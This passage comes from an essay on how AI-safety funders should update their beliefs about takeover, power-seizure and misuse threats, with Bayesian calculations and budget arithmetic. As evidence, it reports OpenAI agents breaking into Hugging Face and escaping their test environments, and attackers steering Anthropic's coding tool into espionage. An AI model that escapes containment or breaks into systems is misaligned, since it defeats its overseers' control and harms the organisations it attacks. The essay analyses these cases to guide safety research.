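Suppose the researcher thinks that an incident like this was 30 per cent likely by now if takeover is the true threat model, 15 per cent if power seizure is, and 20 per cent if misuse is. Her credences then move to about 54, 24 and 22 per cent. On the same guesses, if nothing like it had happened, she should have lowered takeover to 36 per cent, just behind power seizure. Anyone who would not have changed their credences after a year without an incident should be suspicious of how far they moved them after a year with one.

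She also has to count the incident only once, even though it produced a company report, an independent investigation and a great deal of commentary. If she doubled the weight of takeover for each of three articles about it, her credence would reach 84 per cent. Some of the commentary is also about a different question, how OpenAI presented the incident. A piece in Lawfare argues that the break-in happened but that OpenAI presented it in the way that suited the company best, since warnings about an AI's dangers also advertise its power.

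The incident's relevance to takeover depends partly on its cause. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether particular training runs taught the models to misbehave, and whether the developer's fixes would address that. If a few badly designed training tasks caused the behaviour, the incident is weaker evidence about future systems than if the behaviour came from training methods that every company uses.

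### The biology trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best experiment on misuse. The experiment gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model how a scientist would build a virus. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading language models of summer 2025, with safety filters turned off. Few people in either group completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent with AI and 6.6 per cent without).

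The organisers had planned for success rates of about 40 and 19 per cent. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance if AI tripled them.

If AI made no difference, a trial with the usual 5 per cent threshold would find no significant effect about 95 per cent of the time. It would find none 64 per cent of the time if AI doubled the odds, and 27 per cent of the time if AI tripled them. The trial's null result is therefore about 3.5 times as likely if AI made no difference as if it tripled the odds, but only 1.5 times as likely as if it doubled them. Some of the trial's other measures suggest that AI helped a little. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the control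 group reached the step. A later analysis of all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

To update on threat models, the researcher has to connect the AI models of 2025 with a future catastrophe. Suppose she thought those models had a 50 per cent chance of tripling a novice's odds if misuse is the true threat model and a 20 per cent chance if it isn't, and would otherwise have no effect. A result like this one was then 61 per cent likely if misuse is the true threat model and 81 per cent likely if it isn't. Her credence in misuse should fall from 25 to 20 per cent, with takeover rising to 43 and power seizure to 37.

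Professional forecasters and biologists changed their estimates by about that much. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 of them for the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did a trillion dollars of damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The question also covered laboratory accidents and attacks made without AI, so it measures the misuse threat only roughly.

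Parry and colleagues also asked people what their estimates would be if a repeat with newer models found that 25 per cent succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without. The median rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. If the researcher scaled up her misuse estimate by the same factor and left her other estimates unchanged, misuse would go from 25 to 44 per cent of the total and become her leading threat model. A repeat is worth paying for because a plausible result could change what she funds.

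The first trial cost 1.9 million dollars, according to one organiser's personal post, published by METR (2026). That is about 1 per cent of what Coefficient Giving spent on technical AI safety in 2025, so a similar trial would be worth its cost if it made the rest of a budget that size a little over 1 per cent more effective. The organiser thinks the main shortage is of people who can run such studies. The trial took the full attention of four people for over a year, and companies launched four new leading models while it was under way. The organiser proposes running one about every six months, at least while companies can still tighten a model's safeguards after releasing it.

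The same organiser points out that the trial directly tested only one danger, that AI might let novices do laboratory work they otherwise couldn't. Trials with teams of experts would be much harder to design, and a randomised trial of a coup would be impossible.

### Reports of AI-run espionage

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes attackers who manipulated the company's coding tool into trying to break into about 30 organisations. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that some attempts succeeded. By September 2026, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals, was working in a similar way.

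People chose the targets in these cases and the AI did much of the work, so the cases support the misuse theory over the takeover theory. But stealing mailboxes is very different from killing millions of people. Anthropic also warns that it chose its most notable cases and that they aren't typical. Its investigators look for customers who misuse its models, and would probably find some whichever theory is right. If the researcher thinks such reports were 90 per cent likely under the misuse theory and 75 per cent likely under the takeover theory, she should change her credences only slightly.

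The 2026 report also describes surveillance systems built to identify and monitor dissidents, a finding that is slightly more likely if the power seizure theory is right than if the takeover theory is. But governments spied on dissidents long before AI, and a government that already holds power isn't a new group seizing it.

### Threats that give little warning

Evidence about power seizure is much harder to interpret. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that ties between AI companies became more concentrated between December 2022 and June 2026. It uses an index that equals 1 if one company has all the ties and approaches 0 if many companies share them equally. The index was 0.054 for computing hardware and 0.036 for AI models. About 28 equally connected companies would produce an index of 0.036, and that hardly looks like a small group that could take over a country. Technology markets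 also often become concentrated without leading to a coup.

*PowerBench* (2026) measures how much help language models give to users who want to shift power, and whether this depends on who is asking. The results could show whether models would help someone who is plotting to gain power, but not whether anyone is plotting. The paper also explicitly excludes the question of whether this help makes power more concentrated.

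Gradual disempowerment raises the same difficulty, though it isn't part of the running example. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in how people use language models, and distinguishes this from the more permanent, structural kind that Kulveit and colleagues fear. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) explains that the structural kind could be hard to notice because it can build up from many small, often sensible decisions to hand something over to AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that permanent disempowerment requires people to lose both their influence and any realistic way to get it back. A survey of how much influence people have today can measure only the loss of influence, not whether they could regain it. A better test might be whether a tax office or a bank could switch off its AI systems for a month and still do its job.

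The next table applies each piece of evidence separately to the original credences. The likelihoods are guesses, and other people could reasonably choose different ones:

| Evidence | Likelihood under takeover, power seizure, misuse (per cent) | New credences (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 30, 15, 20 | 54, 24, 22 |
| No significant effect in the biology trial | 81, 81, 61 | 43, 37, 20 |
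| Espionage and surveillance reports | 75, 80, 90 | 37, 35, 28 |
| Rising concentration among AI companies | 85, 95, 85 | 38, 38, 24 |

If the four are independent, together they move her credences to 53, 27 and 20 per cent. The break-in accounts for most of the change. Without it, the other three would put power seizure slightly ahead of takeover, by 40 per cent to 38.

Power seizure is hard to test for, partly because it would leave few traces. People planning to seize power would hide it, whereas a company that tests its AI systems for misbehaviour is looking for it. Even such a company can miss warning signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on earlier signs of its models breaking out of their test environments. An outsider would be much less likely to notice a plot among a company's executives.

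If a real threat of power seizure had only a 10 per cent chance of producing clear evidence by now, the lack of such evidence should lower the researcher's credence in the threat from 35 to about 33 per cent. A funder who thinks "we keep seeing AI systems misbehave and we never see a coup" will lower their own credence much further.

If none of the three threats had produced clear evidence, that lack of evidence would itself favour power seizure, because it is the threat least likely to give a warning. Suppose there are no false alarms, and that a real threat of takeover or misuse would have had a 60 per cent chance of giving a clear warning by now, compared with 10 per cent for a real threat of power seizure. Seeing no warnings would then move her credences to 28 per cent for takeover, 55 per cent for power seizure and 17 per cent for misuse.

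Funding can make the imbalance worse. Money for testing AI systems produces reports of AI systems misbehaving, which attract more money for testing. Few people work on power concentration, so few look for evidence of it. A funder can correct for this by paying for observers, such as auditors who check whether an AI has secret instructions to obey one person. She also has a reason to fund work early on threats that give little warning and keep a reserve for those that give more, since she may still get a warning in time to decide where to spend the reserve.

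### How fast the money should move

Suppose the researcher's credences move from 40, 35 and 25 per cent to 57, 25 and 18. If returns are logarithmic, a field should divide its money in the same percentages as the credences, so one that spends 100 million dollars a year should shift about 17 million to takeover. If benefits grow as the square root of spending, takeover's best share rises much more, from 46 to 78 per cent.

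The field would lose less by moving money more slowly than those figures suggest. Under logarithmic returns, keeping the old division of the budget would do as much harm as cutting the whole budget by about 6 per cent. If the field moved the 17 million at once, and that money achieved nothing for a year while some teams closed and others hired, it would need nearly two and a half more years at the better division to make up for that year.

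The funder can avoid most of this cost if its budget is growing. If it puts 40 million dollars of new money into work on takeover, the totals become 80, 35 and 25 million. That is the best division of the new 140 million dollar budget, and no team has to close. Coefficient more than tripled its technical safety grants in one year, so growth of 40 per cent is plausible. In a shrinking field, the same change would require layoffs.

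Whether a single team should change threat models depends on how much time is left. The biology trial gives some idea of how long it takes to get going on a new kind of work, so suppose that changing loses a team 15 months. With five years left, the team would have 3.75 years of useful work on the new threat. If the two threats are otherwise alike, it should move when its credence in the new one is at least a third higher than in the old one. With two years left, it would have only nine months of useful work, and its credence in the new threat would have to be about 2.7 times as high as in the old one. A team working on power seizure, with 57 per cent credence in takeover and 25 per cent in power seizure, should therefore move to takeover if it has five years left but stay where it is if it has two. Both thresholds would be higher if work on takeover were crowded.

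Evidence can also be corrected after it arrives. A funder who moved her money in July 2026 would have relied on an account of the agents' motive that investigators corrected in August. People can also disagree about how strongly the corrected account supports takeover. Someone who thinks the break-in was 1.2 times as likely under takeover as under its rivals should end up with a credence in takeover of 44 per cent, while someone who thinks it was 3 times as likely should end up at 67 per cent. While estimates differ that much, it makes sense to begin with steps that are easy to undo, such as inviting proposals or extending a grant by one year instead of three. Gustafsson's case of the newly published paper illustrates the danger of letting every small shift in credence decide everything.

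Closing a small team is harder to undo than cutting a large one. Alignment research could lose 30 people and still have hundreds who know the subject. If work on power concentration lost 30, there might be hardly anyone left who would recognise new evidence about that threat, and a new team would need a year or more to learn what the old one knew.
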